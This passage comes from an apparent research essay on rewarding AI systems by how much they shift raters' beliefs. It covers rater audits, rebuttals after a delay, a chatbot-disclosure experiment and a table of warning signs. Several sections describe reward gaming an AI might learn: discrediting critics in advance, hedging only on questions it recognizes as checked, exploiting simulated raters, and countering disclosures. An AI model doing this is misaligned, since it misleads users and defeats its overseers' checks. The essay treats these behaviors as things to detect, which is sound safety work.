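The audit needs many raters because it measures how much the gap between two sides changes from one stage to the next. If individual belief changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, each side needs about 1,100 raters at each stage for a fall in the gap from 4 points to 1 to be twice its standard error. That is roughly 4,400 readings, or 370 hours at five minutes each. A developer could run this audit a few times during a project, but not every day.

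Some AIs will refuse to argue for a false claim or will quietly argue against it. The developer should report these cases separately, because they make the advantage of arguing for the truth look larger than it is, as they did in the conspiracy experiments. Half the raters receive an argument for something false. They should agree to this beforehand and get the right answer, with an explanation, as soon as the audit ends.

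### Asking again after a rebuttal and a delay

When the answer to a question hasn't been checked, the developer can at least wait for some of the rhetoric's effect to fade. After the rater reports her credence, she reads a rebuttal from another AI with access to sources, then reports her credence again days or weeks later. The reward depends on the second report.

In another invented example, answer A moves raters from 50% to 70%, and answer B moves them from 50% to 80%. After a rebuttal and a month's delay, A's raters are at 62% and B's are at 54%. A reward based on the immediate change gives A 20 points and B 30, while one based on the later measurement gives A 12 and B 4.

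There is evidence for both steps. Rebuttals more than reversed the false persuasion in the conspiracy experiments, and only about 40% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. The delay also gives raters time to look things up, which brings in outside facts at no cost to the developer.

But smaller effects are harder to measure. If 40% of every effect remains and the noise stays the same, the developer needs about six times as many raters to tell two answers apart. Some raters will also drop out. Waiting a month for each attempt would make reinforcement learning too slow, so the developer would collect delayed ratings for a sample of answers and train a reward model to predict them. That reward model will need new ratings as the AI's style changes.

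If the AI's reward is measured after raters read a rebuttal, the AI also has an incentive to discredit the rebuttal in advance, for example by warning that critics of the claim are dishonest. The audit can catch this. If raters who heard the false side hardly change their minds after reading a sound rebuttal, the AI has taught them to dismiss rebuttals.

### Telling raters how the speaker is paid

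A rational rater can allow for a speaker's motives only if she knows them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested the effect of telling people a chatbot's motives. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed a policy with a chatbot that tried to win their support for it. One group received no notice, and another saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. A third saw the label and a card that began, "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card named the position the chatbot would defend, quoted its instructions and revealed that it was supposed to hide its aim.

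| What people saw | Movement towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Labeling the chatbot as an AI made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew it was one. European rules that took effect a few days after the experiment require chatbots to disclose only that they are AI. Telling people the chatbot's aim halved its effect. These people argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were hardly any angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so leaving early doesn't explain the smaller effect.

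The card contained several pieces of information, so we can't tell from the experiment which one mattered. The card's effect might also fade as people get used to such warnings, and raters who do this work daily would see them constantly.

Because the chatbot argued about policies, the experiment also can't show whether people became better at rejecting bad arguments or just discounted everything. Suppose disclosure halves both movements in the audit example, so that after training they are 10 and 9.5 points instead of 20 and 19. The average accuracy gain would improve from −0.033 to −0.007 because raters are misled less, but they would be no better at telling true claims from false ones.

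The same discount does harm when the AI is mostly honest. If the untrained AI from the example argued for the truth 90% of the time, raters would gain 0.097 on average without disclosure and 0.053 with it. A good disclosure should therefore be specific enough to tell raters whether to be suspicious ("This AI gets more reward the further your belief moves, whether or not it is right") or to give the AI some trust ("This AI loses reward if you end up further from the truth"). Users and raters should both see whichever statement is accurate, because a reward measured on forewarned raters will underestimate the AI's effect on unwarned users. The AI shouldn't know what the rater has read, or it may learn to write arguments that counteract the disclosure.

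Simulated raters can also become too resistant to persuasion. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) found that models trained only to resist wrong answers also resisted right ones, while models trained only to accept correction accepted answers too readily. Training on both raised average accuracy on a balanced test from 48.9% to 63.9%.

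The balanced models changed their answer when they already assigned the alternative a high probability, and were less influenced by how confident the other speaker sounded. This is a useful defense against tone, but they would probably also give too little reward for a true answer to which they had assigned a low probability.

### Questions of value

None of this supplies an answer key for a question like whether a city should ban cars. The safest approach is to reward the AI for what the rater learns while reaching her verdict, and to give no reward for changing the verdict itself. After she reads the answer, she can forecast the findings of studies on traffic, air quality or shop sales in cities that have tried a ban. Her forecasts can be checked against those findings, so accuracy gain can serve as the reward. An AI could still pick facts that suit one side, so the forecasts should cover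 the main considerations for both sides.

If the developer does want to reward the verdict, they can use Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's method of judging each message at the end, which doesn't need an answer key. One of their examples shows why the rater must still have all the information when she decides. She can eat rice, raw legumes or boiled legumes. She learns that rice is unhealthy, that legumes are toxic and that boiling removes the toxins. These facts change which food she should choose, but not what she wants. If she uses the fact about boiling only to judge how useful the other two facts are, and then loses it, the best she can do is eat the rice. If she keeps it, she chooses the boiled legumes.

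Assigning sides by coin flip also still works as a test. If two similar groups hear opposite sides of the car ban and end up 25 points apart, their verdicts depend heavily on which side the coin assigned them. Giving each group the other side's case and asking again shows how much of the gap remains. If it is still large, that is a good reason not to treat either group's change of mind as a sign of a good answer. A small gap doesn't make the final verdict right, since both groups may share a prejudice.

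### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward rises while the gap between true and false sides shrinks | Training favors rhetoric | Go back to an earlier copy of the AI and give checked questions more weight |
| The AI hedges on checked questions and sounds certain on others | It can recognize checked questions | Draw both kinds from the same subjects and word them alike |
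| Calibration is good on training subjects and poor on a held-back one | Good habits haven't carried over | Add harder subjects to training and lower the AI's stated confidence elsewhere |
| The AI states the same few confidence levels whatever the question | It never tries other levels, so the reward can't favor them | Teach a wider range by imitation before reinforcement learning |
| Belief collapses after a rebuttal | The answer left out something important | Reward the later belief |
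| Raters ignore sound rebuttals to false claims | The AI discredits critics in advance | Penalize this tactic and test with fresh raters |
| Raters move less towards true and false claims alike | They discount everything | Make the disclosure more specific, or rotate raters |
| Simulated raters give high rewards for answers that barely move people | The AI exploits a weakness in the simulation | Replace or retrain the simulated rater and repeat the audit with people |
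| On a question of value, two groups stay far apart after hearing both sides | The first argument they heard still decides their verdict | Stop rewarding the verdict and reward accuracy on the related facts |
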